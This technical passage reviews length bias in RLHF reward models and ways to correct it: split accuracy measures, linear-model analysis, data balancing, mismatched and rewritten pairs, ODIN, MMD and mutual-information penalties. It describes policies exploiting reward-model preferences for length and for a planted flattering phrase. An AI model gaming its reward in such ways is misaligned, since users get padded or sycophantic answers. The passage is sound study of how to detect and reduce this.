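A developer with labelled preference pairs can measure reliance on length without generating new answers, by calculating pairwise accuracy separately for pairs where the preferred answer is longer ($A_L$) and pairs where it is shorter ($A_S$). If a reward model overweights length, $A_L$ will tend to be higher than $A_S$.

The gap may reflect easier choices in one group as well as length bias. Comparing pairs with similar differences in length reduces this problem but does not remove it. The answers in the pairs may also differ from those the policy will write, in which case the gap is a poor predictor of the effects of training.

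Overall accuracy is the average of the two figures, weighted by the size of the groups. If $p$ is the share of longer-chosen pairs, then

$$A = p\,A_L + (1-p)\,A_S.$$

For example, a test set might have 1,000 pairs, with the longer response chosen in 600 of them, and a correction might lower $A_L$ from 80% to 70% and raise $A_S$ from 45% to 60%.

| | Longer-chosen pairs (600) | Shorter-chosen pairs (400) | All pairs (1,000) |
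|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the correction | 480 (80%) | 180 (45%) | 660 (66%) |
| Right after the correction | 420 (70%) | 240 (60%) | 660 (66%) |

Accuracy stays at 66%, but the reward model now ranks different pairs correctly. It has lost 60 pairs in which people chose the longer response and gained 60 in which they chose the shorter one. Someone who sees only the total would conclude that the correction had done no harm, and might even think it had no effect.

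If $p$ is the share of longer-chosen pairs, each percentage point of accuracy lost on them requires a gain of $p/(1-p)$ points on shorter-chosen pairs to keep overall accuracy unchanged. At $p = 0.6$, the required gain is 1.5 points. With the shares in Singhal and colleagues' datasets, it is 1.26 points for WebGPT, 1.48 for Stack and 1.71 for RLCD, so a ten-point loss on RLCD would require a 17-point gain. A correction can therefore raise accuracy on shorter-chosen pairs by more points than it lowers accuracy on longer-chosen pairs and still reduce overall accuracy.

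The identity also limits what readers can infer from a published total accuracy. Since $A_L$ cannot exceed 100%, $A_S$ must be at least $(A-p)/(1-p)$. Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT reward model had an accuracy of 61.5% on data where the longer response was chosen in 55.7% of pairs. If the held-out pairs had the same share, the model could have been right on as few as 13% of the pairs where the shorter response was chosen.

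### Why lost accuracy is not a count of lost preferences

The 60 longer-chosen pairs lost in the example are a net figure. The corrected model may have lost 90 pairs that the original model got right and gained 30 that the original got wrong. A developer has to compare the two models' predictions pair by pair to see which preferences the corrected model has lost.

The labels may also be wrong. Suppose that users would, on reflection, prefer the longer answer in 500 of 1,000 pairs and the shorter answer in the other 500. Hurried raters wrongly choose the longer answer in 100 pairs and make no other mistakes, so the longer answer is labelled as preferred in 600 pairs. A reward model that perfectly matches users' considered preferences agrees with the labels on 500 of those 600 pairs and on all 400 of the others, for an accuracy of 90%. A model that has also learned the raters' shortcut gets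 100%. Replacing the second model with the first lowers measured accuracy by ten points, all of which came from matching mistaken labels.

A larger test set labelled by the same raters would reproduce the error. Different raters may make different errors, and a correction that appears to reduce accuracy on one dataset can appear harmless on another. Lamparth and colleagues cite work on a rule that ranks neutrality above information. On the pairs where the rule applied, it matched 58.0% of the human labels in one preference dataset and 40.8% in another.

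The re-rated sample gives an estimate of the legitimate loss. If new raters uphold the original choice in 15 of the 60 lost pairs, the correction has lost about 15 preferences worth keeping, and the other 45 probably came from shortcuts. If they uphold 50, the correction is mostly removing what users want. The shorter-chosen pairs need the same check, because some of the 60 gained pairs may also have bad labels.

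### What removing length does to the policy

A reward model can lose accuracy and still train a better policy, or keep its accuracy and train a worse one. Lamparth and colleagues use a linear model to show how both can happen. They offer it as proof that the outcomes are possible, not as a realistic picture of RLHF.

Each answer has a length $\ell$ and a quality $q$. Among the starting model's answers, both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $\sigma$ (in this model a number, not the logistic function). Users care only about quality, so the true reward is $wq$. The reward model also credits length, with the score

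$$\tilde R = a\ell + wq.$$

Lamparth and colleagues include a further bias, which does not affect the result below. For the optimal policy, the factor $e^{\tilde R/\beta}$ shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the score, divided by $\beta$:

$$\mathbb{E}[q] = \frac{w+\sigma a}{\beta}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\ell] = \frac{a+\sigma w}{\beta}.$$

The average true reward is $w(w+\sigma a)/\beta$. Removing the length term sets $a$ to zero, which leaves $w^2/\beta$, so the change is

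$$\Delta J = -\frac{\sigma a w}{\beta}.$$

With $a = 0.5$, $w = \beta = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.4$, removing the length term lowers true reward from 1.2 to 1.0. With $\sigma = -0.4$, removing it raises true reward from 0.8 to 1.0. In the first case, the starting model's longer answers are better, so rewarding length also raises quality, even though users don't value length. In the second case, its longer answers are worse, so rewarding length lowers quality.

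Part of the loss in the first case comes from weaker training. Removing a term usually shrinks the spread of the scores, and Lamparth and colleagues show that smaller scores act like a larger $\beta$. Here the standard deviation of the score falls from 1.28 to 1, so the corrected policy stays closer to the starting model, and the KL divergence between them falls from 0.825 to 0.5. Multiplying the corrected score by 1.28 restores the original divergence and raises true reward to 1.28, above the 1.2 before the correction. Comparing policies at the same $\beta$ can therefore make a good correction look harmful.

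Lamparth and colleagues do not work out what happens if users also value length for its own sake, but the same algebra covers it. If the true reward is $v\ell + wq$, removing the length term changes average length by $-a/\beta$ and average quality by $-\sigma a/\beta$, so the total change is

$$\Delta J = -\frac{a(v+\sigma w)}{\beta}.$$

The table applies this formula with $a = 0.5$ and $w = \beta = 1$. The last column rescales the corrected score to give the same KL divergence as before.

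| Correlation of length and quality ($\sigma$) | Value of length to users ($v$) | True reward before | After, same $\beta$ | After, same KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| −0.4 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.38 | 1.08 | 1.39 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.20 | 1.54 |

In the bottom row, the reward model's original weight on length was correct, and removing the length term does harm even at equal divergence. In the row above, the reward model gives length more weight than users do, and removing the term is about as good as leaving it unchanged. Lowering $a$ to $v$ gives the best policy at a given divergence, and in that row it would give 1.41. A developer who believes that some preference for length is legitimate should therefore weaken the length term rather than delete it.

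Deleting the length term also differs from making the score uncorrelated with length. In the first row, regressing score on length alone gives a slope of $a + \sigma w = 0.9$, because the slope includes the effect of quality that correlates with length. Subtracting this full slope from the length coefficient leaves −0.4, so the score now penalises length. True reward drops from 1.20 to 0.84 at the same $\beta$ and to 1.18 at the same divergence, even though users in this example don't care about length.

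To use these formulas, a developer needs an estimate of quality that does not come from the reward model. The developer could estimate $\sigma$ from ratings of several answers to the same prompt from the starting policy, and estimate $a$ and $w$ by regressing the score on length and rated quality, again within prompts. The value $v$ has to come from a judgement about users. If length swayed the raters, their ratings will make $\sigma$ look too high and the correction look more harmful than it is.

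The linear model assumes that another hundred words have the same effect whether the answer has fifty words or a thousand. In practice, there is eventually nothing useful left to add, so $\sigma$ can be positive among the starting model's answers and negative among the longer ones the policy writes later. The formula would then predict a loss from a correction that helps. The formula is most credible for small changes around the starting policy.

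If the relation between score and length is curved, a linear correction can have the wrong sign. Lamparth and colleagues added a squared term for the targeted bias, which can stand for length here, and estimated the bias's linear effect from two sets of answers. The estimate was +1.0 when the answers had the same average length as the starting policy's, and −1.4 when they were 1.5 standard deviations shorter. Subtracting the second estimate would increase the reward for length. The answers used to estimate a correction should therefore resemble those the policy writes, but the policy changes during training. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can guarantee that a correction has worked.

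## Balancing or adding preference data

A developer who can retrain the reward model may correct its length bias by changing the training pairs instead of the loss or the score. In 2023 Singhal and colleagues tried three such changes on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, two that remove pairs and one that adds them. Later methods build new pairs from answers to other prompts, or have a language model rewrite existing answers.

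### Three changes to the 2023 datasets

Length balancing drops preference pairs so that guessing the longer answer is right half the time. The developer sorts the pairs by how many tokens longer or shorter the chosen answer is than the rejected one, in bins ten tokens wide. If pairs with a chosen answer about 20 tokens longer outnumber those with one about 20 tokens shorter, the developer drops pairs at random from the larger bin until the numbers match, then does the same for every other length difference.

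Singhal and colleagues used confidence-based truncation to test whether the length bias comes from easy pairs, in which length predicts the choice. They trained a new model on about half the data, selected by an earlier reward model's average confidence on each pair, and reported the version that kept the low-confidence pairs.

Mismatched-pair augmentation adds 25% more pairs. In each new pair, an answer that people rejected for a prompt is labelled as chosen, and an answer that people chose for a different prompt is labelled as rejected. The reward model has to use the prompt to rank these pairs correctly. The added pairs probably also discourage the model slightly from favouring longer answers, since rejected answers in these datasets are more often the shorter ones.

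The table gives pairwise accuracy, then the same-prompt reward–length correlation.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence half | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Mismatched pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

On WebGPT, balancing the preference data eliminated the positive correlation between length and reward, but the resulting model was less accurate than always picking the longer answer, which is right 55.7% of the time. On Stack, balancing also eliminated the correlation, but accuracy stayed well above chance. On RLCD, accuracy fell by seven points and the correlation hardly changed.

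Truncation lowered accuracy on every dataset and barely changed the correlation with length on WebGPT. Removing RLCD's easiest pairs made the remaining ones harder to learn, and they resembled WebGPT's. The model had apparently learned useful things from the easy pairs as well as a preference for length.

Only the mismatched pairs reduced the correlation on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. The one-point gain on WebGPT is within sampling error for a test set of 1,600 pairs, but the gain on Stack, which has 10,000 test pairs, is probably real.

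### What balancing teaches

Balancing drops longer-chosen pairs without asking why people chose the longer answer, so the bread pair and the router pair are equally likely to go. Its effect can be calculated for the rater introduced earlier, who gives weight $a$ to each useful point and $b$ to every hundred words. If balancing keeps a share $s(\Delta\ell)$ of the longer-chosen pairs at length difference $\Delta\ell$ and all the shorter-chosen ones, the log-odds that the longer answer wins become

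$$a\,\Delta c + b\,\Delta\ell + \log s(\Delta\ell).$$

The weight on content stays the same, and the last term acts as a length penalty. If a hundred extra words bring two useful points on average, a rater who cares only about content ($a = 0.3$, $b = 0$) prefers the longer answer in about 65% of pairs. Balancing keeps roughly 55% of the pairs in which the longer answer wins, which subtracts 0.6 from the log-odds of the longer answer winning.

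| What 100 extra words contain | Rater chooses the longer answer | Balanced data imply |
|---|---|---|
| Three useful points | 71% | 57% |
| Two useful points | 65% | 50% |
| Padding | 50% | 35% |

A reward model that learned from the balanced data would overcorrect by penalising length, even though the rater gave length no weight. The same subtraction would have been exactly right if the rater had cared only about length. The slightly negative correlations on WebGPT and Stack fit this account but are too small to confirm it.

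A model can still favour long answers after balancing, as on RLCD. Balancing makes length uninformative in the training pairs, but the model may learn another feature, such as a chatty or detailed style, that increases with length in the policy's answers. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) combines balancing with a length penalty in the reward loss. Bu and colleagues also tested balancing in 2025.

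*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a similar result for a newer dataset. A standard reward model trained on 80,000 pairs still gave scores that correlated with length (0.533) on a separate benchmark, even though the paper describes the pairs as having no explicit length preference. The paper attributes this to the Bradley–Terry objective. However, the correlation appears to be pooled over prompts, so some of it may reflect differences between them.

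### The policies trained on these models

Singhal and colleagues then ran PPO against the altered reward models. The table shows average length in tokens, followed by the win rate against the policy trained on the unaltered reward model. The judges were again language models.

| Reward model's training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No PPO (starting model) | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
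| Unchanged | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Balanced by length | not reported | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Low-confidence half | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |
| Mismatched pairs added | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |

On Stack, the balanced reward model was eight points less accurate than the original but produced a better policy. That policy's answers were shorter than the starting model's, so a bias towards longer answers in the judge cannot explain the wins. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Stack has other features that are easy to learn once length stops being useful. The truncated Stack model was nearly as accurate as the balanced one (59.5% against 61.9%), but its policy lost to the standard one, so accuracy on the original test set would not have shown which of the two to use.

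Lowering the correlation did not always shorten answers either. Adding mismatched pairs on RLCD reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.43, but the resulting policy wrote longer answers than the standard policy and won less often.

### Whether lower accuracy means lost preferences

Balancing changes the amount of training data as well as its composition, and the test set keeps its original imbalance. The fall in accuracy on WebGPT from 61.5% to 52.6% therefore doesn't directly measure the share of human preferences that depended on length.

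Balancing can keep at most twice the number of pairs in which the shorter response was chosen. If the training sets have the imbalances reported for each dataset, balancing removes at least 11% of the pairs from WebGPT, 19% from Stack and 26% from RLCD. It may remove more, because the numbers have to match in every bin. Removing 11% of the data would seldom lower accuracy by nine points by itself, but WebGPT has only 18,000 training pairs and its labels are hard to learn, so the effect of the smaller training set needs measuring. Truncation makes this problem worse because it discards half the data.

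The test set's imbalance favours the original model. Suppose that model was right on 90% of the WebGPT pairs in which people preferred the longer answer and 26% of those in which they preferred the shorter one, while the balanced model was right on 44% and 64%. These figures are invented, but they reproduce both published totals. On a test set with equal numbers of each kind of pair, the two models would score about 58% and 54%, shrinking the gap from nine points to about four. The balanced model would still have learned very little, since guessing would score 50%.

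A proper control is a third reward model trained on a random subset that is the same size as the balanced set but keeps the original imbalance. Comparing this model with the full-data model shows the effect of losing data, and comparing it with the balanced model shows the effect of changing the data's composition. Each comparison should cover several random draws and report accuracy separately for longer-chosen and shorter-chosen pairs. Re-rating should then cover the pairs that the random-subset model gets right and the balanced model gets wrong.

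The developer can give pairs from the larger bin less weight in the loss instead of dropping them. This aims at the same balance and still trains the model on every pair.

### Pairs built from other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses a much larger version of mismatched-pair augmentation. The paper distinguishes a contextual signal, which depends on how well an answer serves its prompt, from artefacts such as length and formatting, which depend only on the answers. Ordinary training pairs cannot always separate the two, because both answers are on topic.

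Their method combines each training example with two others drawn at random. This gives six answers, and pairing them all under the first prompt yields 14 new pairs. In eight, an answer written for the prompt beats one written for another prompt, whatever their lengths. In the remaining six, both answers belong to other prompts and the label is a tie. A tie has a target probability of one half, so its loss is

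$$-\tfrac12\log p-\tfrac12\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p=\tfrac12$. Favouring the longer of two irrelevant answers raises the loss.

Most of the new pairs are too easy for a reward model to learn much from. Liu and colleagues therefore scored a random half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the label. The training set grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. They trained both models from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and tested them on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench2, and by best-of-64 selection on AlpacaEval. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a judge would prefer a model's answers if the answers being compared were equally long.

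| | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average accuracy | 80.6% | 84.2% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Best of 64, average length in characters | 2,992 | 1,770 |
| Best of 64, win rate against GPT-4 | 57.6% | 63.0% |
| Best of 64, length-controlled win rate | 40.5% | 62.8% |

Answers became about 40% shorter and won more often, even without the adjustment for length. The reward models were also used for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to preference pairs without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. They chose the best and worst of five answers to each prompt. The DPO policies' answers also became shorter, falling from 2,416 to 1,723 characters, and their raw win rate rose from 41.1% to 43.3%.

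Accuracy on reasoning fell even though the average rose. A 2-billion-parameter version also lost about two points on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suspect that artefacts affect mathematics and code less to begin with.

It is less clear which part of the method helped. Leaving out the ties lowered the DPO policy's length-controlled win rate only from 52.5% to 51.7%. The new pairs also corrected the length imbalance in the original data, where about 60% of chosen answers were longer than the rejected ones, and more than tripled the amount of training. A comparison with the same number of new pairs of another kind would help separate these effects.

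Liu and colleagues argue that training on the augmented data removes any direct effect of artefacts on the preference. This seems too strong, because the original labels remain in the data and a flexible model could learn to ignore length when answers are off topic but still rely on it when both are on topic. None of the added pairs contrasts useful detail, as in the bread answer, with padding, as in the router answer.

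The method can also mistrain the reward model on qualities that matter for every prompt, such as safety. It labels a rejected answer as preferred when the alternative is irrelevant, even if people rejected that answer for being unsafe, and it can label a safe and an unsafe answer as tied. Liu and colleagues suggest using a safety model to filter out such pairs.

### Pairs built by rewriting

Rewriting answers can separate content from length more directly. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers from 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer was preferred. Content-fixed rewrites keep an answer's meaning but change its length to match the other answer's, for example by removing filler. Length-fixed rewrites keep the length but change the content, for example by dropping details or replacing facts.

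Rewriting an answer at a different length while keeping its content fixed shows whether a preference depends on length. If a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, but prefers B once A is shortened to B's length, the preference has flipped. Kim and colleagues call a pair length-biased when more than half its comparisons flip, which happened in 47% of pairs. For each of these, they add a training pair in which B beats the shortened A, to teach the model that A's advantage was only its length. They also add pairs in which A beats a rewrite of the same length with worse content, to train the model to judge content when length doesn't differ. The result is about 412,000 training pairs.

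The method's weak point is the new label, because a flip shows that the scoring model responded to the rewrite, but not that B has better content. Kim and colleagues discarded the original labels and used the choices of OpenLLaMA-3B, which they elsewhere call an "unaligned base" model. If shortening the bread answer removed a useful cause it had listed, or the scoring model chose badly, the new pair would train the reward model against a preference worth keeping. A classifier checked whether rewrites preserved meaning, but it rejected very few, and it was trained on the same rewrites with labels that assumed each had worked as intended.

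The results for a reward model fully retrained on these pairs give another reason for doubt. The first four rows are RewardBench categories, and the last row covers Chatbot Arena pairs in which users preferred a much shorter answer.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| Difficult chat | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Safety | 33.4% | 52.9% |
| Reasoning | 42.0% | 49.5% |
| Shorter answer preferred | 24.9% | 49.3% |

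On these two-answer tests, the retrained model's scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing, though Kim and colleagues describe it as more balanced across categories. The model lost its bias towards length without gaining much ability to judge content. It still had some of that ability, since its accuracy on RewardBench2's factuality questions, where chance is 25%, rose from 36.4% to 46.1%.

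The policies did better than these figures suggest. PPO on the original reward model gave a raw win rate of 28.5% against a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The two policies trained on corrected reward models reached about 31% and 33%, with answers roughly half as long. Length-controlled win rates nearly doubled, from 19% to about 36% and 37%. The raw gains are small compared with the variation between evaluation runs, in which the starting model's win rate ranged from 22% to 32%.

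*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) labels pairs more safely by rewriting the rejected answer to show the unwanted trait, such as extra length, and keeping the original chosen answer as the winner. If the rewrite adds nothing useful, nobody needs to judge the pair again. Because the padded answer always loses, too many of these pairs could teach the model to favour short answers. Mixing in ordinary Chatbot Arena pairs helps to limit such shifts. The retrained models relied less on all five traits tested, with the largest drops for jargon and vagueness.

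Rewriting can also change the qualities in an answer that should affect its score. According to *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026), the Crome method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) does this to strengthen their influence on the score. For length, this would mean adding or removing a useful explanation so that the reward model learns what makes a longer answer worth reading.

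### When to change the data

Changing the data makes sense when a developer controls the training set, can afford to retrain, and has evidence that the labels or the mix of pairs caused the length bias. Mismatched pairs are the easiest to try first because they need neither new labels nor rewriting. Balancing suits a large dataset if new raters often overturn labels that favour the longer response and the model can still learn from differences other than length. If raters uphold most of those labels, balancing will discard good examples and penalise content that raters prefer. Rewritten pairs can target padding precisely, but people need to check a sample for lost content and incorrect preference labels.

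If the same-prompt correlation hardly changes, as on RLCD, the change to the data has missed the source of the bias. A clearly negative correlation, together with accuracy below 50% on longer-chosen pairs, suggests overcorrection. More even accuracy on the two groups is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues take it as evidence that their model kept its ability while no longer using length as a shortcut, but the two accuracies also converge when a model guesses. Both need to be well above 50%, and training on a random subset of the same size should show whether a shortage of data is lowering them.

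## Separating length from quality during training

A developer can also keep every preference pair and change how the reward model learns from them. Some methods represent length and quality in separate parts of the model and use only the quality part to train the policy. Others add a penalty to the loss when the scores carry information about length. None of these methods needs new labels, but they differ in how much legitimate length preference they remove along with the bias.

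### A small model that absorbs the bias

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained two reward models together on the same preference pairs. The main model had about 7 billion parameters, and the other, which they call the bias-only expert, had 560 million. They gave the smaller model a higher learning rate and added random noise to its inputs to blur their meaning. They expected it to learn only crude patterns such as length. PPO then used only the main model's scores.

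The technique is a product of experts, which in its usual form multiplies the two models' probabilities for each choice and rescales the result. With Bradley–Terry probabilities, this is the same as adding the score gaps:

$$P(y^{+} \succ y^{-} \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta r_{\text{main}} + \Delta r_{\text{bias}}).$$

Each pair pushes up the main model's score gap between the chosen and rejected answers with a strength of $1-P$, where $P$ is the probability that the two models jointly assign to the chosen answer. Suppose the main model scores both answers equally. Trained alone, it would give the chosen answer a probability of 50% and receive a push of 0.5. If the small model scores the chosen answer two points higher, the joint probability is 88% and the push is only 0.12. The main model therefore learns most from pairs that the small model gets wrong, including those where length is misleading.

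On Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, the correction mildly reduced the correlation between score and length, from 0.39 to 0.30 for a reward model based on BLOOMZ and from 0.28 to 0.22 for one based on Llama. The BLOOMZ model's accuracy rose slightly, from 66.9% to 67.5%. Starting from Alpaca, a fine-tuned Llama, PPO lengthened answers by 34% with the ordinary reward model and by 14% with the corrected one. Human judges gave the policy trained with the corrected model a win rate of 57% over the other, counting ties as half a win.

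Nothing in the loss refers to length, so the small model can learn any easy pattern. Shen and colleagues tested BLOOMZ models of several sizes, and the bias-only expert's accuracy rose from 56.4% at 560 million parameters to 66.7% at 7.1 billion, always within a point of the main expert's. A model that had learned only length would be unlikely to gain ten points from being larger. The bias-only expert did learn to prefer length, though. PPO against it alone produced answers about as long as PPO against the ordinary reward model did, and a separate reward model scored the answers from the bias-only run below the starting policy's.

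### Two heads on shared features

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tell the model explicitly which feature to separate. A reward model normally ends in one linear layer, or head, that turns the network's features into a score. ODIN has two heads on the same features, a quality head $r^Q$ and a length head $r^L$. The ranking loss applies to their sum:

$$\mathcal{L}^{R} = -\log\sigma\big(r^Q(x,y^{+})+r^L(x,y^{+})-r^Q(x,y^{-})-r^L(x,y^{-})\big).$$

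A second loss decides which head gets the length signal. With $\rho$ for Pearson's correlation over a training batch and $\ell$ for the number of tokens, it is

$$\mathcal{L}^{L} = \big|\rho(r^Q,\ell)\big| - \rho(r^L,\ell).$$

This loss is lowest, at −1, when the quality head's output is uncorrelated with length and the length head's output is perfectly correlated with it. A third loss, $\mathcal{L}^{O} = |W_Q W_L^{\top}|$, pushes the two heads' weight vectors towards a right angle, so that the heads use different directions in the features.

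A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both of the added losses as far as they concern it. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues use weight normalisation, which represents the size of a weight vector separately from its direction. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}^{R} + \lambda_L\big[\mathcal{L}^{L}(x,y^{+})+\mathcal{L}^{L}(x,y^{-})\big] + \lambda_O\mathcal{L}^{O},$$

with both strengths set to 1. After training, they discard the length head and give the policy only $r^Q$.

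### What the quality head gives up

If longer answers tend to be better, a score made uncorrelated with length penalises length, as in the linear model. ODIN's ranking loss does not prevent this, because the length head compensates for the penalty during training.

Take again the rater who gives weight $a$ to each useful point and $b$ to every hundred words, and suppose that a hundred extra words bring two useful points on average, with some variation. For an answer with $c$ points and $\ell$ hundred words, the two heads can settle at

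$$r^Q = a(c-2\ell), \qquad r^L = (2a+b)\ell.$$

The outputs of the two heads sum to $ac+b\ell$, which is exactly the score the rater uses to choose, so together they fit the data as well as an ordinary reward model. But the quality head alone rewards an answer only for having more useful points than is usual for its length.

For a rater who cares only about content ($a=0.3$, $b=0$), a hundred extra words with two useful points should raise the score by 0.6, but the quality head adds nothing. If the extra words contain only one useful point, the quality head subtracts 0.3, so the shorter answer wins even though the longer one is more useful. The longer answer about dense bread would at best tie with the shorter one if its extra causes were typical for its length. Length balancing implies the same penalty.

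The actual model may lose less accuracy than this, because the correlation between reward and length is computed over a batch that mixes answers to many prompts. A reward model could bring that correlation to zero and still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

### ODIN's accuracy and policies

Chen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model on 22,065 human comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The chosen answer was longer in 66% of the test pairs. The last row of the table can be calculated from that percentage and the two rows above it.

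| | Ordinary reward model | Length loss only | Length and orthogonality losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all pairs | 70.1% | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy, longer-chosen pairs | 86.8% | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy, shorter-chosen pairs | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.4% |
| Model prefers the longer answer | 78% | 74% | 73% |

Because the longer response was chosen in 66% of pairs, a model must gain 1.94 points of accuracy on the other pairs to offset each point it loses on these. The full method lost 4.4 points and gained 6.1, short of the roughly 8.5 it needed, so overall accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Chen and colleagues consider this fall insignificant next to the reduction in correlation. They did not have the lost pairs judged again, so nobody knows how many of those preferences were worth keeping.

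The fall in the pooled correlation greatly overstates how much the correction changed the ranking of answers to the same prompt. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, fell from 0.42 to 0.01 over the test set, but the model still preferred the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, more often than people did. When people preferred the shorter answer, the model was wrong more often than right.

To judge the policies, Chen and colleagues trained many of them with different settings and plotted each one's score against its average length. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers to 300 open-ended prompts with the starting model's, and the score was

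$$50 + 100 \times \frac{\text{wins}-\text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}.$$

Each method's Pareto front connects the policies that no other policy beats on both score and length. ODIN's front lay above the ordinary reward model's at average lengths of 210 tokens or more, both with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm. The ordinary reward model had a wider search, which included length penalties and limits on extreme rewards. Since a front consists of the best runs, a wider search tends to raise it, which makes ODIN's lead more convincing. However, the lead may depend on the data, as ODIN has done less well on WebGPT.

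In one example, which resembles the router answers, two policies were asked to prove that 3 + 5 = 9. The ODIN policy replied in 18 tokens that this was incorrect and the sum was 8. A policy trained on the ordinary reward with a length penalty used 69 tokens to make the same correction, say it was glad to help and invite more questions.

Eight college students also compared policies in three groups, with average lengths close to 220, 238 and 265 tokens. Each group used 60 prompts, and each comparison had at least three ratings. The students preferred the ODIN policies in all three groups, most clearly in the longest. They were following guidelines to value directness and brevity, which may have helped ODIN even at equal average length.

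Matching average lengths makes it unlikely that ODIN won because its judges preferred longer or shorter answers. Lengths can still differ on individual prompts, so a policy can win by writing more where detail helps and less elsewhere, which is a real improvement. But the comparison cannot show which average length users would want. If a correction wrongly discouraged answers of 400 tokens, a test confined to answers of about 240 tokens would not reveal it.

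### Requiring independence from length

A Pearson correlation detects only linear relationships. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead try to make score and length statistically independent, so that the whole distribution of scores is the same at every length. Their ideal is counterfactual invariance, meaning that an answer would keep its score if its length had been different. Preference data do not contain these alternative versions of an answer, so the method aims for independence, which their causal diagram implies for any invariant score.

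The method sorts answers into $M$ bins by length and compares the score distributions of every two bins using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This measure looks for the function, within a chosen class, whose average differs most between two distributions. With a rich enough class, it is zero only if the distributions are identical. The training loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big)\big] + \lambda\sum_{m,m'=1}^{M}\mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r),P_{m'}(r)\big),$$

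where $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence does not guarantee invariance. If content and length follow a joint normal distribution, ODIN's idealised quality head, $a(c-2\ell)$, is fully independent of length, yet a hundred words of padding would lower its score by $2a$. Invariance does not always imply independence either, because a score that responds only to content will still rise with length when a prompt calls for more of both.

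The paper tests two versions of the penalty. The unconditional version requires reward to be independent of length across all answers, $r \perp \ell$. The conditional version applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected answers, so it requires independence only within each group, $r \perp \ell \mid \text{label}$.

Suppose chosen answers are on average 50 words longer than rejected ones, and a reward model agrees with every label, scoring each chosen answer 1 and each rejected answer 0. This model satisfies the conditional version, because score does not vary with length within either group, but it violates the unconditional version, because longer answers score higher overall. To satisfy the unconditional version, it would have to score long answers below short ones with the same label.

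The conditional version therefore leaves more room for wanted and unwanted length preferences alike, since only conditioning on the prompt and the useful content would distinguish between them. ODIN's length loss is also somewhat more lenient than a rule applied to all answers together, because it treats chosen and rejected answers separately.

The experiment on length used Llama 3 8B and the AlpacaFarm preference data. Both versions gave better win rates at a given length than an ordinary reward model with a tuned length penalty. Wang and colleagues do not report pairwise accuracy, so any loss of accuracy on human preferences is unknown. They also had the reward models rank 50 answers to each prompt, and found that models with stronger regularisation ranked shorter answers higher. They interpret this as less bias toward long answers, but beyond some point it is overcorrection.

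Their results on other biases do not settle which version is better. In one dataset, they put "Yes, you are right" before the chosen answer in 80% of pairs and before the rejected answer in the rest. After PPO on the ordinary reward model, the policy included the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 93% of test prompts. The unconditional version reduced this to 63% and the conditional one to 20%, although the conditional version is more lenient in theory. In classifying film reviews, the conditional version again left less bias, but its policies were right only about 59% of the time, against 88% for the unconditional version. On shoe reviews, the conditional version was more accurate. The two versions also used different values of $\lambda$ in the review experiments, which makes them harder to compare.

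### Hiding which answer is longer

The method in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, published in December 2025, is called DIR. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another and is zero only when the two are independent. The aim is to maximise

$$I(\text{predicted choice};\,x,y^{+},y^{-}) - \lambda\, I(\text{predicted choice};\,b),$$

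where $b$ records whether the chosen answer is the longer one. The ordinary ranking loss takes care of the first term. The second is hard to compute, so the method minimises an upper bound on it with the help of a small classifier.

The classifier $q$ receives the difference $\Delta h$ between the network's final features for the chosen and rejected answers, and learns to guess $b$. The reward model then changes its features to reduce

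$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\log q(b_i \mid \Delta h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q(b_j \mid \Delta h_i)\Big].$$

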